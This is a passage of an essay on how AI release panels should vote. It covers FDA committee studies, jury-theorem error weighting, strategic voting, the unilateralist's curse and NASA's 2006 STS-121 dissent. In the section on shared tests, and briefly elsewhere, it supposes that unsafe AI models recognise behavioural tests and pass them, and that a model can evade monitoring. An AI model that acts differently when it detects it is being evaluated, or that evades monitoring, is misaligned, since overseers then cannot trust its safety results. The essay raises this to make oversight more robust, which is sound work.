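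The proposed explanation is that members who must vote without hearing other votes have to question their colleagues beforehand, while those who will hear other votes first can participate less in the discussion. If this is right, the voting rule changed how members behaved in the hours of discussion before the vote.

The researchers estimate that these broader discussions accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. The rest, which would include any reduction in herding, was not statistically significant. But it was almost as large (0.247 on the study's scale, compared with 0.273 for discussion), so herding could easily have mattered too.

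### Did the committees give better advice?

More disagreement is useful only if it leads to better decisions. The researchers therefore looked for wrong go decisions by following 215 drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a decision as wrong if the drug left the market because of safety or effectiveness problems, or if it later received a new or stronger boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

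| Later outcome | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting | Statistically significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) | No |
| New boxed warning, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | Yes |
| Stronger boxed warning, among drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | No |

All three raw percentages fell, but only the result for new boxed warnings is statistically significant. Problems have had less time to appear in newer drugs, so the adjusted figures compare how quickly they appeared. By that measure, the rate of new boxed warnings fell by about 94%, which is suspiciously large for a change in how people vote. The adjusted estimate for stronger warnings showed an increase, but it was too imprecise to mean much. Only 11 drugs left the market in total, so a few chance events could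 explain the difference in that outcome.

The committees do not seem to have reduced wrong gos just by refusing more drugs. They recommended 67.2% of drugs before the switch and 72.1% after it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The study could not count wrong no-gos.

In the same study, 27 of the 70 drugs approved before the switch (39%) had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 77 of the 145 approved afterwards (53%). Counting later warnings as well, the proportions were 59% and 57%. So the proportion of drugs with a boxed warning hardly changed, but the warnings came earlier. That is good for patients, and better discussions may have helped bring it about.

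A more cautious FDA could also have produced this pattern. The agency had faced years of criticism over Vioxx, and in September 2007, weeks after the switch, Congress gave it new powers over drug safety. It was also tightening its rules on members' financial conflicts. The study's main results held when limited to the three years on either side of the switch, and when comparing meetings under the same chair. Those checks make a slow trend or a change of chair less likely explanations, but they cannot separate the effect of the voting rule from the effects of other changes at the FDA in 2007. The study is good evidence that unanimity fell, reasonable evidence that discussions improved, and weak evidence that the new rule made drugs safer.

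### Herding, agreement and answers to different questions

Earlier studies of the same committees differ on why unanimity was so common. In *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s' Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2010) examined 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old system, and 17 were unanimous. They found few closely divided votes and many large majorities, and concluded that most of the unanimity came from real agreement between experts.

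Urfalino and Costa were more worried that members who voted aloud could be answering different questions. In February 2005, the FDA asked 32 members whether the overall balance of benefits and risks supported selling Vioxx in the United States, and 17 said yes. But four of the 17 added conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children, and Urfalino and Costa thought this amounted to answering another question. Without those four votes, there would have been no majority. At another meeting that year, a member changed a "no" to a "yes" after hearing that colleagues who had voted yes had the same reservation.

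When members vote silently and explain their votes afterwards, their comments cannot change how the next voter understands the question. But members may still have different conditions in mind. A member who would accept a release only to vetted customers cannot honestly answer yes or no to "Should the company release this model?" The chair needs to find this out before the vote and put the narrower release to the panel as a separate question.

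Newham and Midjord studied far more votes, 10,466 on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. They found a similar fall in unanimity, from 48% to 29%. To separate herding from real agreement, they built a statistical model that uses the order of the votes. The comparison is more convincing because that order usually followed the seating plan and was unrelated to members' education or whether they were regular members.

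By one estimate, about half the panel members were willing to let earlier votes sway them, but only about 9% of votes cast in sequence were different as a result. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes often match what a member already thinks. Temporary members were more easily swayed than regular ones (55% against 38%).

Their model assumes that members are equally well informed when they vote under either system, so it cannot detect an improvement in the discussion. The *Management Science* study measures discussion directly but treats herding as part of the unexplained remainder. The split between better discussion and less herding is therefore uncertain. A panel doesn't need to know the split, because simultaneous voting is the remedy in either case. The studies also draw on many of the same meetings, so their agreement about the fall in unanimity is not independent confirmation.

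### Whether to vote at all

Some FDA leaders have wanted fewer votes of any kind. In February 2023 Robert Califf, then the agency's commissioner, said that a committee's purpose was "not to produce gladiator votes" (Eglovitch, 2023, *Califf*). He thought that committees gave their best advice on questions other than whether to approve a particular drug, which full-time officials should decide, and that members needed more time to discuss the issues. By January 2024 he was saying that most meetings did not need a vote (RAPS, *Califf says major effort underway to reform advisory committee meetings*).

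Califf had a fair point about what a vote count leaves out, but the FDA also had a reason to dislike votes that went against its decisions. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although no member of its advisory committee had voted in favour. Daval and Kesselheim (2023), in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*, describe the outcry as unprecedented in the agency's history. The FDA could have played down the disagreement more easily if the committee had discussed the drug without voting.

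*FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that two of Califf's senior colleagues defended voting. Peter Stein, who ran the office responsible for new drugs, said that members who vote have to explain why they said yes or no. Richard Pazdur, the head of the agency's cancer centre, said that companies hear what they want to hear in review meetings, whereas a vote makes the message clear. His argument applies even more to an AI company, because the executives who receive the panel's advice also want to launch the model and could probably find something encouraging in three hours of discussion.

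Committee members like voting too. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members, and 87% gave voting the highest possible score for importance. The firm 3D Communications separately surveyed more than 400 members, and 95% wanted to keep votes on benefits and risks. These results are weak evidence that voting improves decisions, since few people would willingly give up their own vote.

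A 2025 episode better shows how officials can use a panel that never votes. The FDA invited a group of experts to discuss boxed warnings on hormone treatments for menopause. They gave short presentations in turn, and the FDA did not ask them to deliberate together or recommend anything. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, later said that the agency's decision to remove the warnings was "based on" the panel. Craven (2026) reported in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* Daval and Kesselheim's objection that the FDA was seeking advice after making up its mind. A vote on a stated question would have shown whether the group supported the decision. But the experts also lacked the long joint discussion that Califf wanted, so the episode doesn't count against his proposal.

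The FDA returned to voting committees in 2026, after a change of leadership. In July, a committee considered deramiocel, Capricor's heart therapy. Fidler reports that it voted 9 to 3 against the claim that the company had "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. According to Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, members worried that the trial's statistical significance depended on how the company had treated data from a few patients. The FDA had not directly asked them about the therapy's wider effect on skeletal muscle. The vote gave a clear answer to one question, and the discussion showed why the evidence was weak and what a better analysis would have to address.

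An AI panel should therefore discuss the evidence first and then vote on specific findings, such as whether the company has shown that its safeguards would stop a determined novice. This gives executives a definite answer and still leaves them the final decision, which Califf wanted to protect. The panel should also know in advance which questions it will vote on. Daval and Kesselheim note that in 1992 the US Institute of Medicine recommended consistent votes on important questions. If executives can choose after the discussion whether to hold a vote, they can skip the votes they expect to lose.

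### Public and secret ballots

Simultaneous voting keeps votes hidden only until everyone has voted. The FDA then publishes each member's name and vote. It considers secret ballots, which would permanently hide how each member voted, generally unsuitable because it wants to understand each expert's opinion and know whose it is.

Urfalino and Costa give a fuller argument, based on a distinction the philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew in 1791. An expert may depend on somebody who can reward or punish them for their vote. A secret ballot removes that pressure if secrecy is compulsory. Otherwise, the powerful person can demand to see the vote. But an expert may also gain directly from the result, for example by owning shares in the company. A secret ballot doesn't remove that interest, and it makes the interest's influence harder to spot. Urfalino and Costa think the FDA and its critics mainly fear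 this second problem, which is why almost nobody proposes secret ballots there.

Secret votes could protect employees on an AI company's panel from executives who want to launch and may control their promotions. But many employees also own shares whose value depends on successful launches, which is a reason to make their votes open.

Secrecy also fails whenever the vote is unanimous, because the result reveals how everyone voted. If seven members each have an independent 90% chance of voting "go", they will all vote "go" about 48% of the time (0.9^7). Even a six-to-one vote might not protect the dissenter, since the others heard the discussion and can probably guess who it was.

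As a compromise, a company could have members submit signed votes and reasons to a board committee, and give executives only the count and the unsigned reasons. The board could then check whether members who own shares vote differently from the others, and executives would find it harder to punish anyone for a vote. Executives could still often recognise a specialist by their reasons, and no study has tested this arrangement on a release panel.

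### When the members are colleagues

The evidence on simultaneous voting comes from outside experts who meet in public and then go back to their own jobs. Members of a company's internal panel work together every day and report to the same few people. The *Management Science* researchers acknowledge that these differences could make the effect of simultaneous voting larger or smaller. Colleagues may risk more by disagreeing, which would make its protection more valuable. But they may also speak more freely without an audience, in which case simultaneous voting would help less. Permanent members can also trade favours or vote with their future influence in mind, which the study's theory doesn't cover.

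A more basic difficulty is that colleagues often know one another's positions before the meeting. Califf complained that FDA advisory committee members receive a thick book but cannot talk to each other beforehand, according to Medtech Insight's *US FDA Advisory Committee Formats Can Spur Unhealthy Dynamics*. Employees of an AI company, by contrast, may have been discussing the model for weeks. If a vice-president has already told everyone that it is ready, they will know that view even if they all vote at the same moment. The panel would do better to collect private written assessments before the discussion starts, as in structured elicitation, and have its most senior member speak last.

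Experience of working together may help a panel. In the *Management Science* study, committees whose members had attended more meetings together had broader discussions, and Newham and Midjord found that regular members were less likely to follow the crowd. Both findings are reasons to prefer a standing panel to one that the company assembles for each release. However, familiarity may be less helpful inside a company, where colleagues may control each other's careers, unlike members of public committees.

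Hidden profiles are probably at least as serious a problem in a company as at the FDA, where every panel member receives the same briefing materials. At an AI company, one team tests for biological risks, another handles security and a third watches how employees use the model, and each may have seen something the others have not. Before anyone gives an opinion, the chair can ask each member for evidence the others probably lack. In later experiments, Stasser and colleagues found that groups discussed more of their unshared information when members knew each other's areas of expertise.

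If the panel votes on several questions, it should collect all the ballots before announcing any result. Otherwise members can infer from the count on the first question how their colleagues are likely to vote on the next.

These rules take only a few minutes of a meeting, so a company doesn't need strong evidence to justify trying them. It could also test them by comparing members' written assessments from before each discussion with their final votes, to see who changed their minds and in which direction. Members should sometimes change their minds after hearing new evidence, but if they nearly always move towards the view of the most senior person in the room, the company is effectively getting one person's opinion.

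## How many objections should stop a release

Even when panel members vote honestly and independently, the panel needs a rule for turning their votes into a decision. If six members of a nine-person panel vote go and three vote no-go, a majority rule releases the model and a single-veto rule stops it. Which rule is better depends on how often the members are right, how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before the vote, and how much more damage releasing an unsafe model would do than blocking a safe one. Once a company has even rough estimates of these, it can calculate how many objections should block a release.

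### Condorcet's jury theorem

The calculation builds on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and that each member has the same probability p, above one half, of answering correctly. It also assumes that the members' mistakes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth.

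If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If each member is right less than half the time, a majority is less accurate than a single member. For example, a majority of nine people who are each right 40% of the time is right only 27% of the time. Adding weaker members can also make a panel less accurate. Five experts who are each right 80% of the time have a 94% chance of a correct majority, but adding four people who are each right 55% of the time lowers that chance to 90%.

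Condorcet's theorem gives every mistake equal weight. Under majority rule, the nine-member panel would release 10% of unsafe models and hold back 10% of safe ones, but hardly anyone thinks those two errors are equally harmful.

### Weighing the two errors

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best rule when the two errors cause different losses and one answer is more likely than the other from the start. For a release panel, let π be the chance that the model is unsafe, judged before anyone votes. Let C1 be the loss from a wrong no-go and C2 the loss from a wrong go. Of the n members, k vote no-go.

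Before the vote, the odds that the model is unsafe are π to 1 − π. An unsafe model draws a no-go from any given member with probability p, and a safe one with probability 1 − p, so each no-go vote multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). Each go vote divides them by the same amount. After the whole vote, the odds have therefore changed by a factor of p/(1 − p) raised to the power 2k − n. Holding the model back is the better choice if the new odds, multiplied by C2, exceed C1. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

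(2k − n) · ln(p/(1 − p)) > ln[(1 − π)C1 / (πC2)]

Suppose a panel has nine members who are each right 70% of the time, the prior chance that the model is unsafe is 10%, and a wrong go is 100 times as bad as a wrong no-go. The right-hand side is ln(9/100), or −2.41, and ln(0.7/0.3) is 0.847. Blocking is then justified if 2k − 9 exceeds −2.84. That means k must exceed 3.08, so four objections should block. If a wrong go is 1,000 times as bad, k must exceed 1.72, so two objections should block. If the two errors are equally bad, blocking takes six objections, because the model was probably safe to begin with.

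| Objections that block | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back | Best rule if a wrong go costs this many times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 9.9% | 9.9% | 4 to 21 |
| Four | 2.5% | 27% | 21 to 114 |
| Three | 0.43% | 54% | 114 to 620 |
| Two | 0.04% | 80% | 620 to 3,400 |
| One | 0.002% | 96% | 3,400 to 18,500 |

If any one of nine panelists can stop a release, the panel will almost never approve an unsafe model. But it will also stop about 96% of safe ones, because at least one panelist will nearly always object by mistake.

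Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. If each wrong no-go counts as one unit of damage and each wrong go as 100, the four-objection rule leads to about 496 units of damage, the three-objection rule 526, a single veto 864 and majority rule 1,077. Holding back every model would lead to 900, so with these weights a single veto is barely better than having no panel and releasing nothing. The three- and four-objection rules differ little, so a company that can't decide between them has little to lose by choosing the stricter three-objection rule.

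If a wrong go does more than about 18,500 times as much harm as a wrong no-go, even nine go votes cannot justify a release. Nitzan and Paroush list as a corollary that the decision-maker should act without consulting the experts when the stakes or the prior are lopsided enough. This threshold is lower when the experts are less accurate. If the members are right only 60% of the time and a wrong go does 1,000 times as much harm, no combination of their votes would be strong enough evidence to release the model.

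The inputs are guesses, so a company should check how much the answer changes when they do. With a cost ratio of 100, the threshold stays at four objections whether members are right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The prior probability that the model is unsafe matters more. The threshold rises to five objections if that probability is 1% and falls to two if it is 50%. A panel reviewing a minor update could reasonably require more objections to block a release than one reviewing a model with new abilities, provided the company sets the threshold before anyone knows how the members are likely to vote.

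The formula also assumes that members vote on a question of fact, such as whether the model is safe by an agreed definition. If the question is instead "Should the company release this model?", a careful member will already take into account the damage a wrong go would do, and may vote no-go at a 2% chance of catastrophe. If the company then lets two objections block the release because a wrong go would do so much damage, it has counted that damage twice. It is cleaner for members to vote only on the facts and for the voting rule to account for the harm of wrong decisions.

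### When everyone reads the same tests

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A secret ballot stops members from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it does not make their mistakes independent, because they share evidence, methods and concepts. For example, jurors who hear the same misleading witness can all make the same mistake.

Suppose the company's tests come out clean for every safe model but also for some fraction of unsafe ones, say 5%, perhaps because those models recognise that they are being tested. If every member votes as the results indicate, the panel will release 5% of unsafe models. If each member instead misreads the results 30% of the time, a panel of nine deciding by majority would release 14%. A larger panel would correct more of these misreadings, but even one with thousands of members would still release 5%,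 because it can't correct the tests themselves. A stricter rule could get below 5% only by holding back models whose tests were clean, and it would hold back safe and unsafe ones alike.

A unanimous vote should be less reassuring when panel members rely on the same evidence. If nine members are each right 70% of the time and err independently, nine go votes reduce a 10% chance of danger to about 1 in 18,000. If all nine rely on one set of tests that misses 5% of unsafe models, their votes reduce it only to about 1 in 180. If releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one, that chance is too high to release the model, however many experts agree.

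Theorists have tried to preserve Condorcet's optimistic conclusion by assuming that votes are independent given the shared evidence. According to the encyclopedia, members must then be more often right than wrong whatever the shared evidence is, even when it is misleading, which is rarely plausible. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes only that the evidence supports the correct answer more often than the wrong one. Larger groups still do better under this version, but their accuracy levels off below 100% because a group "cannot beat the facts".

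Deference has a similar effect. Suppose each of a panel's nine members, judging alone, is right 70% of the time. If one is a respected leader and each of the others copies the leader's view half the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, compared with 90% if everyone judged independently. That is only three percentage points better than the leader alone.

A company that wants better decisions should therefore usually pay for a second, different kind of evidence before it adds a tenth panel member. If two test methods each miss 5% of unsafe models and their failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of unsafe models would get past both. But the failures may well be related, because a model that recognises one behavioural test may recognise another. Evidence about security or access limits would thus probably add more than another batch of prompts.

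Pressure from management can also make members err together. *When Consensus Acquits*, a working paper on collective verdicts, argues that if somebody may have captured a court, the judges should trust a unanimous conviction less than one with a dissenter. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example of this logic. Suppose there is a 2% chance that pressure would make all nine panel members vote go, whatever they thought. A nine-to-nothing vote for release then leaves a 3.6% chance that the model is unsafe, whereas an eight-to-one vote leaves only 0.03%.

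If a panel has voted go unanimously on its last ten models, its next unanimous go vote is weak evidence for release. A release still shouldn't require an objector, because a company that wanted to launch could easily supply one.

### Voting against one's own judgement

A strict rule can also change how people vote. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the other jurors vote guilty. But if they all do, the defendant is probably guilty, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence has a reason to vote guilty anyway. In their model, honest voting is never stable under unanimity, and the rule leads to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than many alternatives.

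The same reasoning applies to a panel on which any one member can veto release. With nine members and a cost ratio of 100, as before, a worried member's objection changes the outcome only if the other eight vote go. If those eight voted honestly, the odds that the model is safe are about 3,400 to 1, even after allowing for the ninth member's worry, so that member does better to vote go. But all nine can reason this way, and if they do, eight go votes no longer reflect eight favourable opinions.

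The theory predicts that each worried member will vote "go" about a third of the time. The panel then releases 0.34% of unsafe models, roughly 170 times the rate under honest voting, and still holds back 87% of safe ones. An honest panel that required three objections to block a release would let through nearly as few unsafe models (0.43%) while holding back only 54% of safe ones. Strategic voting slightly reduces the total damage from the single-veto rule, from 864 units to 814, because it softens a rule that is too strict given how harmful each kind of error is. The four-objection rule does far less damage, at 496 units, than the single-veto rule does with either kind of voting.

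People do behave this way in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers into groups of three or six, varied the voting rule, and let some groups talk before voting. When the rule required unanimity, a large fraction of volunteers voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well.

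The main reply is that real juries talk, and sometimes fail to reach a verdict. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added each of these features to the model. In both cases honest voting became stable under fairly general conditions, and unanimity outperformed every other rule. Discussion lets members find out how many of them are worried before they vote. If they all want the same thing and only two of the nine are worried, those two can see that the pooled evidence favours release and withdraw their objections. If five are worried, everyone can vote no-go. In effect, the panel applies the four-objection rule during the discussion, whatever its formal rule.

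*Deliberative Voting* generalises the point with a model that allows any form of discussion before the vote. In that model, the same outcomes are possible under every voting rule except the two that require unanimity, either to release or to stop. A company deciding whether four or five objections should stop a release may therefore gain more from improving the discussion than from refining the number.

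All this depends on members telling one another the truth. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) found that under a unanimity rule, debate can reveal everything the members know only if they are known to share the same preferences. An AI company's head of product and head of security seldom share the same preferences. If one of them wants to launch and the other can veto the launch, the first has a reason to play down a worrying result.

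Mathis (2011), in *Deliberation with Evidence*, reversed that finding by letting members show proof of what they know. Unanimity then became the only rule under which members always shared all their information. A panel that gives every member a veto should therefore require members to show evidence, such as the security test logs, rather than just report that the tests "looked fine".

A simpler remedy is to pick the right threshold from the start. *Commitee decisions* shows that if members' preferences and beliefs are similar enough, then under the best rule no member gains by voting dishonestly when the others vote honestly. In the nine-member example, where four objections block release, a worried member's vote matters only if exactly three others have objected. A fourth worried opinion is then just enough to justify holding the model back, so the member has no reason to vote otherwise.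 These results concern idealised voters, and no one has tested them on a panel deciding about an AI model, but they count against adopting a single veto merely because it sounds safe.

### When many developers decide separately

Every rule so far concerns one panel, but several developers may be considering equally dangerous releases at the same time. A single-veto rule lets any one panelist stop their own company's release, but if the industry has no regulator, another company can still go ahead with its own.

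*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this situation, in which several agents care only about the common good and any one of them can take a step that would affect everyone. If each follows its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic agent effectively decides for everyone. Honest mistakes are enough to cause this, even without greed or recklessness. If a release would be harmful and each of five developers independently has a 30% chance of thinking otherwise, there is an 83% chance that at least one will go ahead.

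Good panels reduce the problem without removing it. Suppose each of the five companies has a nine-member panel, and four objections stop a release. Any one panel would release an unsafe model 2.5% of the time, but if the panels' mistakes are independent, there is a 12% chance that at least one of the five will. If three objections were enough to stop a release at every company, that chance would fall to about 2%. Each company would then hold back 54% of safe models, though the chance that at least one of the five would release a given safe capability would still be more than 95%. The public would therefore lose little from the stricter rule, but the companies that held back would lose a good deal, so they are unlikely to adopt it on their own.

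Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which agents who could each act alone give weight to the others' views before doing so. An AI company could treat a rival's decision to hold back a similar model as evidence against releasing its own. If four competent rivals have examined the same capability and declined to release it, a fifth company should suspect that it has missed something.

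The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that progress often depends on people who act without general consent, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general habit. It has less force for releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because a society can learn from a bad experiment only if it can stop it. The curse is also weaker if developers rely on the same public tests, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes, and each additional developer will add little to the chance that someone wrongly releases a model.

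### Rules in use

No existing panel appears to have derived its rule from error costs.

| Body | What it takes to proceed | What one objection does |
|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | The FDA decides, whatever the count | Adds one to the count |
| NASA flight readiness board | The chair decides after a poll | The chair can override it after recording it |
| NASA launch-day poll | Every station reports go | Holds the countdown |
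| IPCC summary | Governments agree on each line | Holds up the line while delegates negotiate |
| Proposed council for a UN AI panel | Two-thirds of 40 governments | Adds a footnote |

No number of advisory committee votes binds the FDA, although a committee is usually said to support or reject a drug by majority. The agency's regulations treat a majority of the voting members as a quorum. Its guidance on voting procedure recommends questions that are not leading and avoid double negatives, but it sets no pass mark or rule for abstentions. Because the vote is only advice, officials can treat a seven-to-five vote differently from a unanimous one, whereas a fixed majority rule would ignore the margin.

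The guidance also lets the chair or the responsible official hold a second vote on a reworded question. This does no harm when the result is advisory, but if four objections could block a release, executives who were one vote short would have a strong incentive to ask for new wording. A binding panel should therefore allow a second vote only when the members themselves say they misunderstood the question.

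Proposals for AI bodies often include two-thirds rules. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that a council of 40 governments should need a two-thirds vote, or 27 governments, to change the experts' text. Any 14 governments could therefore block a change. The council would need the same majority to approve the whole report if it could not reach consensus, so 14 governments could also block publication. They defend this rule on grounds of speed and precedent at the UN General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those are sensible reasons for a body that writes reports, but they have no bearing on how often a release panel would be wrong.

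A rule that just says "two-thirds" also leaves open whether the burden of proof is on those who want to release a model or those who want to hold it back. If a nine-member panel needs two-thirds in favour of release, four objections block the release, which matches the best rule at a cost ratio of 100. If it needs two-thirds in favour of holding the model back, blocking takes six objections, and the error rates swap, so the panel releases 27% of unsafe models and holds back 2.5% of safe ones.

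The same fraction also represents different strengths of evidence on panels of different sizes, because the formula depends only on the margin between the two sides. If members are right 70% of the time, a six-to-three vote shifts the odds by a factor of about 13, and a 20-to-10 vote by a factor of nearly 4,800. In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, a companion essay, Nitzan and Paroush likewise find that the best special majority depends on the size of the group, its members' ability and the bias towards the status quo. However, 30 experts who have read the same briefing book do not provide 30 independent opinions, so requiring a high fraction may be a crude but reasonable correction for their shared mistakes.

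### Abstentions and quorum

The formula assumes that everyone votes one way or the other, but members may abstain, fall ill or have conflicts of interest. How the panel counts missing votes can decide the result. Suppose three of nine members abstain, four vote go and two vote no-go. If release requires two-thirds of the votes cast, the panel releases the model. If it requires six go votes, the panel holds the model back, because abstaining has the same effect as objecting. If four objections are needed to block release, the panel releases the model, since only two members objected and the abstentions have the same effect as go votes.

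Stating the rule as a margin avoids this. In the worked example with a cost ratio of 100, a release is justified whenever go votes outnumber no-go votes by at least three, however many people vote. With a ratio of 1,000, the margin must be at least six. A four-to-two vote would fail under either ratio. A margin rule also sets a minimum quorum, since two people cannot produce a margin of three.

Panels should not count abstentions from members who lack relevant knowledge or have a conflict of interest. But when a specialist abstains because the tests never addressed the question, that is a warning. When the FDA's committee voted on the main evidence for Aduhelm in November 2020, ten members voted no and one was uncertain. Reporting "uncertain" votes separately, with reasons, shows the decision-maker whether a member lacked expertise or the company lacked evidence.

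A release panel's quorum rule should specify the fields that must be represented, with a deputy for each, because headcount alone is of limited use. If seven of nine members are present but the two absent are the only ones who understand biological weapons, the panel isn't competent to vote on that risk. Without such a rule, whoever schedules the meeting can also affect the outcome by choosing a day when a sceptic is away.

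### Vetoes for specialists

Counting objections works badly when only a few members can see the danger. Imagine a panel with three specialists in biology, three in computer security and three in loss of control. Each judges only their own field, is right 80% of the time, and objects only if they see a danger there. If a model is dangerous only in biology, at most three members can have a justified objection. A panel that needs four objections to block a release will therefore block this one only if at least one specialist in another field objects by mistake. Even when all three biologists object, there is a 26% chance that nobody else does and the model is released. Overall, the panel would release about 48% of such models.

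Nitzan and Paroush's general theorem accounts for unequal knowledge by weighting each member's vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. A member who is right 90% of the time gets more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. When the prior and the losses from each kind of error cancel out, the first member should outvote five of the second. Nobody has the data to calculate these weights for a release panel, but the panel can approximate them by voting separately on each field and letting only that field's specialists decide whether to block.

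The number of objections required still matters within a field. If two of a field's three specialists must object to stop a release, the biologists will stop 90% of the models that are dangerous in their field, and the panel as a whole will hold back 28% of the models that are safe in all three fields. If one specialist's objection is enough, the biologists will stop 99% of the dangerous models, but the panel will hold back 87% of the safe ones.

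NASA's launch-day poll shows when an individual veto is practical. Shortly before lift-off, the launch director asks each station, such as the engine or weather team, whether it is go. A no-go ordinarily holds the countdown until the team resolves the problem or the launch window closes. False alarms are rare because each station monitors something different and engineers have written down in advance most of the conditions that should stop the count. If each of 15 stations wrongly objected to one launch in 200, their vetoes would stop only 7% of sound launches. If they were wrong as often as the experts in the nine-member example, they would stop more than 99%. A wrong no-go also does little harm, because a hold usually delays the launch by hours or days.

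An AI panel more often asks a specialist to make a broad judgement than to check a measurement against a limit, so the comparison with NASA supports only a narrow veto. A company could let its head of security block a release if outsiders had stolen credentials that gave access to the weights, or let its lead biologist block one if a planned test had not been run. For general unease about security or biology, it would be better to require two objections out of three to stop a release.

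Some dangers come from a combination of abilities in different fields. A model that is only moderately good at biology and at evading monitoring might be dangerous because it can do both, yet neither group of specialists would have grounds to block it. The whole panel therefore needs to vote on the model overall, in addition to the separate votes by field. Any specialist who vetoes a release should also have to name the claim in the safety case that fails, so that the company knows what to fix.

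## Recording dissent and overruling the panel

A decision rule settles what a panel recommends, but members who lost the vote may still disagree. If the panel only advises, the decision-maker can also overrule most of its members. A written record of the disagreement lets others judge both sides' reasons, and NASA produced an unusually good one in 2006.

### The shuttle launch that two officials voted against

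In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted no-go on the space shuttle Discovery's next flight, STS-121, because they were worried about foam insulation falling off the external fuel tank. In 2003 a 1.67-pound piece had knocked a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way home. On the next flight, in 2005, a one-pound piece came off another part of the tank. NASA removed that part, but the tank still had 37 smaller pieces of foam, called ice-frost ramps, that kept ice from forming on metal brackets. Engineers tried a new ramp design, but it did worse than the old one in the wind tunnel (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*), so managers chose to fly with the old ramps until they had a better design.

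The biggest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed only about a tenth of a pound. But computer models indicated that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and that one could do catastrophic damage if it came off at the worst time and place. NASA therefore gave the ramps its worst risk rating, "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006) explains in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that this meant the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point if NASA flew with them about 100 times, but it planned only about 17 more flights.

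The flight readiness review lasted two days, and everyone on the board except O'Connor and Scolese voted go. Both men crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" before signing the certificate of flight readiness. Scolese wrote instead, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle." He added that he would not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station. O'Connor wrote much the same.

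O'Connor and Scolese's position was less contradictory than it looked, because they thought the risk to the vehicle was unacceptable but the risk to the crew was acceptable. Foam damage would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, but it might make the shuttle unsafe to bring home. The astronauts could then wait in the station, which could support them for about 82 days, while NASA prepared a second shuttle to fetch them. But the second shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor admitted that launching it would have been a difficult decision.

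O'Connor also thought that the shuttle programme should not accept this risk on its own authority, but that NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, could. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, he voted no-go partly to make sure that Griffin made the decision. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin was already in the room and formally accepted the risk there.

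SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) reproduces the press conference where Griffin gave his reasons the same day. He doubted that a catastrophe was "probable", because the shuttle had flown 114 times without losing a vehicle to the ramps. He did not believe he was risking the crew. He also thought a delay would squeeze the remaining station flights into the last years before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, when the pressure to launch would be worse.

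Griffin's first argument is weaker than it sounds, because he was thinking of the next 16 flights and the rating covered about 100. A 50% chance of a loss over 100 flights is only about a 10% chance over 16. The rating also fits the shuttle's history, since it implies a 45% chance of completing 114 flights without a loss. Griffin and the engineers who chose the rating could therefore both have been right. His second argument was much stronger, and both dissenters accepted it. The third was a judgement about the whole programme, and Griffin pointed out that it was not the safety chief's job to worry about the schedule four years ahead.

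A reporter asked Griffin how he would explain a launch that two senior officials had opposed. He replied that if NASA stood down whenever anyone objected, it would not need an Administrator. He said everything his staff told him was advice, which he had to weigh before deciding.

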